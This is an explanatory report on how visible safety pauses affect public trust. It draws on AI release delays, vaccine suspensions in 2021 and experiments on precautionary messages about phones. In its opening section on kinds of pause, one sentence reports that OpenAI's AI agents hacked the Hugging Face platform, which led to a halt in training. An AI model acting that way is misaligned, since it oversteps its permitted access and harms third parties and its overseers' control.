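# Whether Visible Safety Pauses Raise or Lower Public Trust in AI Developers

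## What is a safety pause, and whose trust can it change?

A safety pause is a publicly known, temporary stop in the release, sale or use of a product because of a possible hazard. Governments and manufacturers have long paused vaccines, drugs, cars and aircraft, and companies that build artificial intelligence now do the same with their models. A pause is called a release delay if the public doesn't have the product yet, and a suspension if people already use it. In a recall, the maker asks buyers to return a product or bring it in for repair.

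It is hard to predict how a pause will affect public trust, because people can draw different conclusions from the same announcement. In August 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said it was pausing some work on its models after finding that a forthcoming one, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), this came days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that it had no need to slow down because its safeguards were already strong enough. A reader could conclude that OpenAI is careful, since it gave up time against a competitor, or that it had built something dangerous. Both conclusions could be right, and neither shows whether Anthropic was better prepared or just less cautious.

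### Kinds of pause

Five features separate one pause from another.

- Before or after release. OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra ahead of a planned October debut, as Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported; European governments suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in March 2021, after millions of people had received it.
- Voluntary or ordered. OpenAI made its own decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas national governments, not the manufacturer, stopped the AstraZeneca vaccine.
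- After harm or on suspicion. OpenAI halted model training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Fortune (2026) linked to Astra's late release; it also slowed Astra because it could not "rule out" critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- With or without a substitute. When the United States and South Africa paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021, Americans had other vaccines and South Africans had none, as PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* recounts.
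- With or without a stated end. European governments stopped the AstraZeneca vaccine until the EU's drug regulator had given its opinion; when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off an open model in 2025, Samaa TV quoted him as "not yet sure how long it will take us".

Real cases often fall between the two extremes. By 10 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU regulator, had 30 reports of blood clots among roughly 5 million recipients of the AstraZeneca vaccine (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022, *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*). People had been harmed, but nobody had yet shown that the vaccine was the cause. The stated end of a pause can also be a set of conditions instead of a date. OpenAI says it held back certain larger training runs while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them, and restarted one on 28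 August 2026. Such conditions are resumption criteria if the organisation publishes them in advance.

The AstraZeneca suspension and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra differ on most of these features, which is one reason to be careful about applying lessons from the first to the second.

### Four objects of trust

Trust in AI can mean trust in the paused product, the organisation that makes it, the regulator that oversees it, or the whole class of technology. These can differ. In March 2021, a person could consistently have thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, its maker honest, the EMA alert and vaccines in general a good thing. Spillover occurs when a pause also changes attitudes towards products or organisations that were not paused.

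The standard account of trust in organisations is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. People must see that party as acting towards them by its own will, which fits a company or a regulator much better than a vaccine. A separate word, confidence, is therefore useful for the belief that a particular product is safe and works. Mayer and colleagues also warned that researchers who don't specify who is trusting whom tend to switch from one object of trust to another without noticing.

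Polls on AI make it easy to confuse trust in the technology with trust in its developers. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose by nine points, to 36%, between August 2025 and May 2026. That figure covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any one developer gained or lost trust. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, reported on models and companies separately: 55% said a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI models, and 51% said it would increase their trust in AI companies. Among respondents who opposed a pause, more said it would increase their trust in companies (31%) than in models (21%).

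Of the four, the regulator is the hardest to identify in the case of AI. Europeans knew which body would rule on the AstraZeneca vaccine. Just Capital's respondents disagreed about who should monitor AI safety, with 23% choosing a federal agency like the one that approves drugs, 18% choosing an industry coalition, and 20% not sure. When a developer voluntarily delays a release, there may be no public body for people to credit or blame.

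The four also do not change independently. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, which draws on two large American surveys about the Johnson & Johnson pause, found that the pause's effect on unvaccinated people depended on how much they already trusted the public health authorities.

### Trust, perceived risk and behaviour

Perceived risk is how likely and how serious people think a harm is, regardless of the actual risk. It is a judgement about a situation, while trust is an attitude towards someone in it. In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust and perceived risk together determine whether a person takes the risk. A pause could therefore raise trust in a developer but still reduce use of its product, if news of the pause raised perceived risk even more.

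A pause can also make people notice a risk they had never weighed. Mayer and colleagues borrow an example from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, of someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon and never considers the alternative. Most people take medicines, and perhaps use chatbots, in much the same way. Once an announcement has made the danger explicit, continuing to use the product becomes a choice.

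Behaviour is a third, separate thing. People may go along with somebody they distrust because they have no alternative, or because outside controls protect them. An employee whose firm has adopted an AI system may use it daily and still think poorly of it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans reported using AI more even as their views of it soured. Hesitancy, a reluctance to accept or use an available product, can also delay a decision without changing it in the end.

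### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers have four main instruments, and each captures something different.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | The trust, confidence or perceived risk that people report | Answers depend on the wording and on who takes part |
| Survey experiment | The difference between people who read about a pause and a randomly chosen group who did not | Reading a short text is unlike living through weeks of news, and the effect may fade |
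| Uptake or sales | What people do | Supply, price and a lack of alternatives also affect it |
| Share price | What investors expect the company to earn | It mixes reputation with lost sales and legal costs |

According to PLOS Blogs, both vaccines that governments paused in 2021 had major supply problems at the time, so a drop in vaccinations could have reflected either patients' fear or a shortage of doses. Share prices couldn't be used to gauge trust during OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 because the company was still preparing for an expected stock market listing.

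Instead of measuring trust before and after an event, pollsters often ask people whether it changed their minds, or would. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) showed that the answers mislead because people report the level of their attitude when asked about the change in it. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution. Their opening example is a 2017 Alabama poll that asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Some 29% answered "more likely". Few of them can have warmed to Moore because of the allegations. They wanted to say that they supported him anyway, and the question gave them no other way to say it.

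Let Y(1) be a person's attitude after learning of a pause, and Y(0) the attitude they would have held without that news. The effect of the news is Y(1) − Y(0). A change question asks in one step whether that difference is positive or negative, so the respondent has to work out Y(1), imagine Y(0) and compare them. Many just report Y(1). When Graham and Coppock let a random set of respondents state their level of support before the change question, the exaggeration shrank substantially.

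After the Johnson & Johnson pause, a poll that circulated on Twitter asked people whether the news made them more or less confident. Graham and Coppock proposed asking people instead how confident they are in the vaccines now, on a five-point scale, and how they would have answered before the announcement. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives an estimate of the change. This estimate came closer to the results of randomised experiments than asking about the change directly, although it still measures only what people believe about their own attitudes.

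Just Capital's 55% figure is decent evidence that Americans approve of caution, but weak evidence about how a particular company's announcement would affect trust. Respondents were predicting how they would feel about a hypothetical pause. That pause covered AI development in general and was meant to allow more careful evaluation of each model. The question included no bad news, whereas a real pause usually comes with a reason to worry. People who use AI every day were also more likely than others to say that a pause would raise their trust a lot, as one would expect if some of them were really expressing how much they like AI.

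In a before-and-after measurement, researchers ask about people's current level of trust at two points in time and calculate the change. Two American survey series make this possible for AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from a probability-based panel in February–March and June–July 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes three waves since October 2024 that track use, trust and views on regulation separately. The latest wave of each series had closed by 1 August 2026, days before OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing Astra, so both provide a baseline for that episode against which a later wave could be compared.

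Even then, other things happen between two surveys. Two study designs deal with this.

In a difference-in-differences study, researchers take the change over time in places that had a pause and subtract the change over the same period in similar places that did not. The result is the estimated effect of the pause, provided that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without it.

In a regression discontinuity study, researchers compare people just before a sharp cut-off, such as the hour of an announcement, with people just after it. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a sudden jump in the outcome at the cut-off is the estimated effect of the announcement.

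Jain and Lorgelly used the first design to study vaccine uptake, comparing 19 European countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine with nine that did not. Uptake in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the pause, which supports the comparison. Its main weakness is that people in the nine countries could read about the suspensions elsewhere. If that news also discouraged them from getting vaccinated, the comparison understates the effect of the pause.

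*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) used the second design. Its cut-off was 17:00 on 18 March 2021, when the EMA held a press conference to vouch for the vaccine, and its data came from an online survey already running in and around Luxembourg. The basic estimate uses only the 132 of 696 respondents who answered close enough to the cut-off. The study concerns the end of a pause, not its start, and since 15 governments brought the vaccine back within hours, it cannot separate the effect of the regulator's statement from that of the governments' decisions. It also measures what people intended to do that week, whereas Jain and Lorgelly measured what whole populations did over about two months, so the two studies could reach different answers and both be right.

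### When less trust is the right result

None of these instruments measures whether trust should have gone up. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else, rather than simply to increase trust. She would judge trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability. Organisational researchers use a similar list of ability, benevolence and integrity, as in Colquitt and Rodell's *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*. These judgements are always about something in particular. O'Neill might, for example, trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

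People can misplace both trust and distrust. O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* compares the investors who gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff with the parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine out of a mistaken fear. A poll of the investors before the fraud came to light would have shown high trust, even though Madoff didn't deserve it.

A fall in confidence after a pause can be correct, because people should think less of a product when they learn that it is more dangerous than they had assumed. From April 2021, for example, 12 of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly studied restricted use of the AstraZeneca vaccine in younger people, so policy there came to match the view of young adults who had grown warier of it in March. By the same reasoning, a rise in trust is a mistake if the developer paused for show. O'Neill notes that bare information about attitudes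 is most useful to those who want to influence them, such as political parties and advertisers. It is useful in the same way to an AI developer deciding how to announce a delay. Members of the public deciding whether to rely on the developer need evidence about its conduct, which a poll of other people's attitudes does not provide.

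## Why might a pause raise trust, and why might it lower it?

A pause can raise trust because of what people learn about the developer, and lower it because of what they learn about the product.

### Reasons for trust to rise

Every developer says it takes safety seriously, so the public can't use such statements to tell a careful developer from a careless one. A costly signal is more useful because it is an action that would not be worthwhile for a developer without good intentions. Delaying a release can be one, since the developer gives up sales and a rival may reach the market first.

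*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI. Its case study on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. The report counted the delay as a costly signal because Anthropic could not recover the cost later. It also warned that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences.

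A high cost is not enough to make a signal informative. Suppose that a delay costs a developer C in lost business and earns it P in good publicity. The product is hazardous with probability h, and releasing a hazardous product would cost the developer L. Pausing then pays if

hL + P > C.

A careful developer has more reason to pause than a careless one, because it cares about harm to other people as well as its own legal bills. A pause therefore distinguishes the two only if it costs enough to deter careless developers but not careful ones. If the publicity is worth as much as the lost business, as critics have alleged of some AI delays, both kinds of developer will pause and the public will learn nothing about their motives. The same is true if the delay costs almost nothing, for example because the product wasn't ready to sell.

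Trust could also rise because a pause is evidence that somebody was checking. Outsiders normally have to trust that a monitoring system works and that the people who run it can overrule the people who want to sell. Anyone who followed the AstraZeneca suspension, for example, could conclude that the system could detect a very rare problem. This should reassure people most about the products that stay on the market, because regulators would presumably have stopped those too if they had seen a similar warning.

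A suspension reassures people less than a release delay does, because the checks before release may have missed something.

### Reasons for trust to fall

Most people can't test a vaccine or an AI model themselves, so they judge its safety partly by what better-informed people do. If the company that built a product, or the agency that approved it, suddenly halts its use, people naturally infer that the organisation has seen something worrying. The product then seems riskier, even if the organisation describes the halt as purely precautionary. People may also trust the organisation less, especially if it had vouched for the product.

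Another argument is that people lose trust more easily than they gain it, which the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) called the asymmetry principle in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. He gave several reasons. Accidents and lies are specific, visible events, whereas good management mostly consists of days when nothing happens. People give bad events more weight, and they find the sources of bad news more believable. Distrust also tends to sustain itself, because people avoid those they distrust and interpret new events in light of their suspicion.

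Slovic's data came from 103 college students, who rated how much each of 45 imaginary news items would raise or lower their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had powerful effects, while good news, such as a year without reported safety problems, had little. The only good news that made a substantial difference was an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

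That exception is relevant to pauses because it concerns the power to stop something dangerous. But the students were judging an outside board with a standing legal power. A developer that pauses its own product has shown it was willing to stop once, and it can decide differently next time.

Slovic's data are weaker evidence than the principle's fame might suggest. He asked students to predict how their own trust would change, a kind of question that Graham and Coppock showed to be misleading. The good and bad items also differed in size, since a cover-up is a much bigger event than an uneventful year. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. A pause might therefore do less damage to a developer that people already trust.

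News of a pause can also change as people pass it on. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed a framework for this called the social amplification of risk. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on information about an event, such as a suspension, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller by choosing what to repeat and how to interpret it. The audience then reacts, for instance by refusing the product or demanding new rules. Those reactions spill over to other products, companies and regulators, and the effects may be far larger than the original harm.

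The amount of coverage may matter as much as its tone. Sandman and colleagues (1993) describe the sociologist Allan Mazur's argument that the more technical information the media provide about a disputed risk, the more concerned the audience becomes, even if experts find the information reassuring. If Mazur is right, a developer could explain a pause accurately, get accurate coverage, and still leave the public more worried.

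### A worked example

A pause can raise trust and perceived risk together, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and that one in five products from each group is hazardous. Careful developers pause 90% of their hazardous products and 10% of their harmless ones. Careless developers pause 20% of their hazardous products and 1% of their harmless ones.

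The table applies these rates to 1,000 planned releases. The last column keeps the same assumptions, except that careless developers also pause 30% of their harmless products to get publicity.

| Developer and product | Planned releases | Pauses | Pauses if careless developers seek publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, hazardous | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Careful, harmless | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Careless, hazardous | 100 | 20 | 20 |
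| Careless, harmless | 400 | 4 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 154 | 270 |

If no developer pauses for publicity, careful developers account for 90 + 40 = 130 of the 154 pauses, so hearing of a pause should raise someone's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 130/154, or about 84%. Hazardous products account for 90 + 20 = 110 of the pauses, so the estimated chance of a hazard should rise from 20% to 110/154, or about 71%.

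This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols is

P(careful | pause) = P(pause | careful) × P(careful) / P(pause) = 0.26 × 0.5 / 0.154 ≈ 0.84.

The 0.26 is the share of all products that careful developers pause: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1.

A person who reasons this way would think much better of the developer and much worse of the product. A poll with a single question about "trust" could record the change as a rise or a fall.

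Now suppose careless developers do pause for publicity. The chance that the developer is careful becomes 130/270, or about 48%, slightly lower than before the announcement. The chance of a hazard is 110/270, or about 41%, still double its starting value. So the developer gets no credit for the pause, but the public remains more worried about the product. This harms careful developers most, because they accepted the losses that come with a pause, and their imitators have made it worthless as a sign of care.

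A pause has no effect on trust when careful and careless developers pause equally often. Careful developers pause 26% of the time. Careless developers match that rate if they pause 27.5% of their harmless products. If they pause more than that, a pause lowers trust in whoever announces it.

The public could better judge whether a developer that paused is careful if it knew whether the hazard was real. When some developers pause for publicity, one that paused a hazardous product has a 90/110, or 82%, chance of being careful. If the product turns out to have been harmless, the chance is only 40/160, or 25%. Without publicity-seekers, even a false alarm reflects well on the developer, because careful developers are behind 40 of the 44 pauses of harmless products. So the more developers pause without a good reason, the more a developer needs to prove that it had one.

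The example also shows how much monitoring helps. When nobody pauses for publicity, 846 of the 1,000 products go ahead on time, and 90 of these (about 11%) are hazardous, compared with 20% of all products. For a developer known to be careful, 10 of the 370 products that go ahead on time are hazardous, or under 3%. So although people lose confidence in the paused product, they should gain confidence in everything else the developer sells.

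The most doubtful assumption is that careful and careless developers create hazards equally often. If 10% of careful developers' products are hazardous and 30% of careless developers' are, the probability that a developer is careful rises to about 73% after a pause, instead of the 84% under equal rates. The increase is smaller because having a hazard to pause for is itself evidence of carelessness.

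### Experiments on precautionary messages

Psychologists have studied whether people see precautions as a sign of care or of danger, mostly in connection with mobile phones and their masts. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence that the radio waves are harmful, yet many recommend precautions. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, set out two rival hypotheses. Precautions might make the risk seem smaller by raising trust in the people managing it, or people might take them as a sign that the risk is real.

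In the first of two experiments by Wiedemann and Schütz, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read a short text in which an international commission called the current exposure limits adequate. Some versions added a sentence about a precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter. Participants rated how threatened they felt by "electrosmog" on a seven-point scale. Those who read about a precaution felt more threatened (F = 3.95, p = 0.009), and the F value implies that the precautions explained about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Half of the texts also mentioned scientists' doubts about the limits, which made no detectable difference. People seem to have reacted more to the precautions than to the stated uncertainty, although the researchers thought their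 sentence about uncertainty might have been too weak.

The second experiment had 84 participants, and the precaution was a call by local authorities for residents to be involved in siting masts. Feelings of threat did not rise significantly, but trust in public health protection was lower among those who read about the precaution (F = 5.53, p = 0.021), by roughly half a standard deviation if the groups were of equal size. That is a large effect for one sentence of text, but the estimate is very imprecise because the sample was so small.

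Larger studies found smaller effects. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) again found higher perceived risk and no gain in trust, among 639 people at two Swiss universities. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment with 3,902 students in nine countries, including India, Brazil, Japan and the United States. The experiment varied the type of precaution, how the text framed it, and whether students rated phones or masts first. Results differed from country to country and gave only partial support to the idea that precautions increase perceived risk, and no support to the idea that they calm people down.

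*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2020) combined the experiments in a meta-analysis. Information about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). With an effect of 0.17, the average person who read about a precaution felt more at risk than about 57% of those who had not, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

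Even this small effect does not always appear. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, tested 1,717 Australians recruited to resemble the general population, whereas many participants in earlier studies had been students. Precautionary advice did not raise perceived risk compared with a basic text or no text.

Boehmert and colleagues hoped to find a better way to word the advice. In an earlier focus-group study, people had found it contradictory to be told both that there was no evidence of harm and that they should take care. One said of the authorities, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on." The Australian experiment therefore included a version explaining that the advice was meant to give worried people something they could do. This explanation made no difference. Readers of another version, which explained why the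 precautions work, rated phones as 0.33 standard deviations more dangerous for anyone who took no precautions. That explanation was by far the longest addition, so its length may have contributed.

In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,448 people in Germany and Greece information about 5G, with or without tips for reducing their exposure. The tips raised only one of three measures of perceived risk, the danger of using a phone without precautions, and only in Germany. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (2026), the same group tested 2,169 people in the same two countries. They registered in advance their prediction that simple advice would increase worry and reduce trust, but it did neither. It did again make people rate using a phone without precautions as more dangerous,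 by 0.27 standard deviations. A longer text that explained how precaution differs from prevention left readers 0.19 standard deviations more worried than the basic text did. The difference between countries was far larger than these effects of wording, with Greeks 1.19 standard deviations more worried than Germans.

Experiments have mostly found no effect of precautions on trust. In his doctoral thesis, *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (2018), Böhmert (who also publishes as Boehmert) judged the early evidence inconclusive. In the 2026 experiment, average trust in radiation protection authorities was 4.44 out of 7 after the basic text and 4.42 after the simple advice. The closest result to a rise was among Greek participants in 2025, but it was statistically significant in only one of two analyses (p = 0.047). Precautions have raised perceived risk slightly in some experiments and not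 in others, and no experiment in this series has shown that they reliably raise trust.

The experiments' results may differ because they tested different kinds of precaution. The early experiments mostly described measures taken by authorities, such as stricter limits. The later ones gave people tips they could follow themselves. In 2026, Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues found that readers of such tips felt better able to reduce their exposure, and suggested that measures taken by institutions may leave people feeling at the mercy of others' decisions. No experiment has compared the two kinds directly. If this explanation is right, the early results are the better guide to pauses, because the public can do nothing about a company's decision to withhold a model.

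Böhmert's own experiments also suggest that precautionary advice increases perceived risk mainly in people who are not anxious by nature, although the pattern depended on how he measured perceived risk. This would fit the idea that precautions alert people to a risk they hadn't considered, since anxious people may have worried already. The advice did not make participants more anxious at the time. But people may still change their behaviour when their attitudes change little or not at all. In a Swiss study that Böhmert reviews, 54% of people who received a booklet with precautionary advice tended to change how they used their phones over the next two weeks, compared with 35% of those whose booklet lacked it.

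### From messages to real pauses

These experiments tested short messages about protective measures, which differ from a real pause. Phones stayed on sale throughout and nobody gave up any income, so there was no costly signal for participants to notice. Participants read a few paragraphs at most and never learned what happened afterwards, whereas a real pause can be in the news for weeks. The questions about trust concerned public health protection or a radiation authority, not a company. In the two recent studies, the authority was a fictional agency with no reputation to gain or lose.

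The objection is strong when applied to trust. A developer earns credit for a pause mainly by giving something up, and the experiments didn't include that sacrifice. Because of this, their failure to find a rise in trust is little evidence of whether a pause with a real sacrifice would produce one. The result does suggest that announcing a precaution is a poor way to gain trust when the developer gives up nothing.

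The findings on perceived risk are more likely to carry over to real pauses. Some participants inferred danger from a single sentence about a precaution, even though the same text called the existing limits adequate. A real pause is usually much stronger evidence of a hazard, because someone has stopped a product they wanted to sell or use. Its effect on perceived risk could be well above 0.17 standard deviations, but it could also be smaller if people already knew about the hazard.

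In the results on wording, explaining the motive for a precaution didn't reduce perceived risk, and explaining how the precaution worked increased it on one measure. A developer that explains its pause well may therefore still find that people are warier of the product. These results don't justify secrecy, because the worked example shows that a careful developer can gain a lot when the public learns that the hazard was real.

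## What happened to confidence when COVID-19 vaccines were paused in 2021?

Governments paused two COVID-19 vaccines in spring 2021 after a small number of recipients developed serious blood clots. Confidence in both vaccines fell sharply. Willingness to take any COVID-19 vaccine was much less affected, although researchers disagree about how far it fell in Europe and for how long.

Austria withdrew one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 7 March, and Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the vaccine altogether on 11 March, according to Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*. By 15 March, 18 countries had suspended it, including France, Germany and Italy. Three days later the EMA announced that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of these countries soon resumed using the vaccine. Denmark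 did not, and the Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* gave three reasons: a possible link to blood clots, an epidemic that was under control, and a supply of other vaccines.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a nationwide pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April. Americans had received nearly 7 million doses, and the agencies knew of six women who had developed clots, one of whom had died, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The agencies had to explain the decision under extreme time pressure, according to *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning about the clots, CNN (2021) reported.

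### Confidence in the paused vaccines

YouGov was already surveying Americans for *The Economist* when the Johnson & Johnson pause began. *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm* (Jacobson, 2021) reports that 52% of people who answered before the announcement thought the vaccine was safe, compared with 37% of those who answered afterwards. The share who thought it unsafe rose from 26% to 39%. Opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed. Both groups answered the same poll within days of each other, so the announcement is by far the most likely cause of the difference.

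People's willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell even further. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, which drew on more than 40,000 responses a week, the share of unvaccinated adults wanting a vaccine who would accept Johnson & Johnson's fell from 47% on 12 April to 19% about a week later. Among women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to get vaccinated, it fell from 46% to 17%. Younger women faced the highest risk of clots, but men and older people turned away from the vaccine to a similar extent.

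Many Americans who heard about the pause may not have known enough about who was at risk to judge their own risk. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed 34,284 American adults in the three weeks after the pause ended. Two-thirds had heard of it, and just over 40% of those gave blood clots as the reason without prompting. Only 12% of the people who mentioned clots said the clots occurred mainly in women.

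Confidence in AstraZeneca's vaccine fell similarly in much of Europe. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) cites YouGov polls from Germany, France, Italy and Spain in which the share of people who thought the vaccine unsafe rose by 18 percentage points in three weeks, and by 27 points in Italy. For *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021), Sønderskov and colleagues asked people in Denmark in late March to rate the safety of either AstraZeneca's or Pfizer's vaccine, chosen at random, from 0 to 10. AstraZeneca's averaged 5.35 and Pfizer's 8.26. Among people hesitant about vaccination, AstraZeneca's averaged 2.55.

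The suspension did not cause all of that gap. Sønderskov and colleagues had not asked about safety before March, so they could not measure a change. *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* reports that people in Germany already had a low opinion of the AstraZeneca vaccine's safety before the suspension, partly because of early doubts about whether it worked in people over 65.

VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* describes a difference-in-differences study by Deiana and colleagues, who used Italian vaccination records to compare uptake of the AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccines. Daily doses of the two had followed parallel trends until 11 March, when Italy's medicines agency withdrew an AstraZeneca batch. The agency suspended the whole brand on 15 March and allowed it again four days later. After vaccination resumed, Italians received 63 fewer AstraZeneca doses a day per 100,000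 inhabitants than the earlier pattern implied, a shortfall of 55%. Two weeks later the shortfall was 86 doses, or 58%.

Deiana and colleagues argue that patients' reluctance, rather than a shortage of vaccine, caused the shortfall. The shortfall was larger in regions where more people had searched online for "thrombosis", and smaller in regions that had suffered more COVID-19 cases, where the vaccine's benefits would have been more obvious. But their method may exaggerate how many people refused. Each person who switched from AstraZeneca to Pfizer widens the gap between the brands by two doses, because there is one fewer AstraZeneca dose and one more Pfizer dose.

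### Spillover to other vaccines in the United States

On 9 May 2021, Jeffrey Zients, who coordinated the White House's pandemic response, told CNN that confidence in the vaccines overall had increased after the Johnson & Johnson pause. Jacobson checked the claim against the available polls and rated it half true. Most of the polls showed that the pause had little effect on general willingness to get vaccinated.

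In YouGov's weekly polls, the share of Americans who were unsure about vaccination or against it fell from 40% in early April, before the pause, to 32% in early May. A poll by Ipsos for Axios found that about 20% were "not at all likely" to get vaccinated, about the same as in January. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a larger survey, which the US Census Bureau ran every two weeks, and found no significant change in the trend in hesitancy after the pause. But the data ended on 26 April, so the study could have missed any effect that took more than two weeks to appear.

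The COVID States Project, a group of university researchers, interviewed some of the same people before and after the announcement. Its report *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* found that awareness of the pause was extremely high but vaccine hesitancy did not rise. Among people who answered twice, hesitancy fell slightly, largely because a fair number who had been hesitant in early April had got vaccinated by the end of the month. The project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* used a regression analysis and also found no effect on intentions to get vaccinated.

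Salmon and colleagues found that vaccine hesitancy grew during the pause, but no faster than before it, so the pause is unlikely to have caused the growth. They recruited 56,193 unvaccinated adults through web addresses that no longer led to a working site, and counted people as hesitant if they planned to wait, or would probably or definitely refuse. The hesitant share grew by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, 0.4 points a day during it, and not at all afterwards.

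The hesitant share of the unvaccinated group may have grown without anyone changing their mind, because keen people were getting vaccinated every day and leaving the group. A calculation from the study's figures supports this. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Before the pause | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, as a share of all respondents | 68% | 64% | 61% |
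| Hesitant, as a share of the unvaccinated | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Hesitant and unvaccinated, as a share of all respondents | 42% | 43% | 40% |

As a share of everyone who answered, hesitant people were about as common during the pause as before it, and slightly less common afterwards.

Some groups did react, though a national average can hide such changes. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling before the pause, rose during it and then levelled off. *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* (Hamel, Lopes and colleagues, 2021), a separate poll by the American health policy research organisation KFF, also found a stronger reaction in one group. In that poll, 39% of unvaccinated Hispanic women said that the news had changed their mind about vaccination, compared with about 20% of all unvaccinated adults.

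The pause also made people who already had doubts more worried. Hamel and colleagues found that, among adults who were not ready to get vaccinated right away, the share who feared serious side effects rose from 70% in March to 81% in April. Among women in this group, it rose from 77% to 92%. The group stayed about the same size over that month, so little of the rise can have come from more confident people leaving it. Hsieh and colleagues likewise found that hesitant people became more concerned about the safety and effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines.

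More worry did not lead to less vaccination, at least in the short run. In the KFF poll, the share of adults who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose from 61% to 64% between March and April, and from 61% to 66% among women, whose worries had increased most. Fears grew mostly among people who had not been about to get vaccinated anyway. They may have become harder to persuade later, but nobody measured this.

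Much of the remaining disagreement comes from questions that asked people whether the pause had changed their minds. In Salmon and colleagues' survey, 43.1% of unvaccinated respondents said information about the pause made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. In the KFF poll, only 7% said the news had made them less likely to want any COVID-19 vaccine. KFF let people answer that the news had not changed their mind, and 56% did. Salmon and colleagues first gave respondents a short description of the clots and then asked about its effect. Their question was prone to the response substitution that Graham and Coppock warned about.

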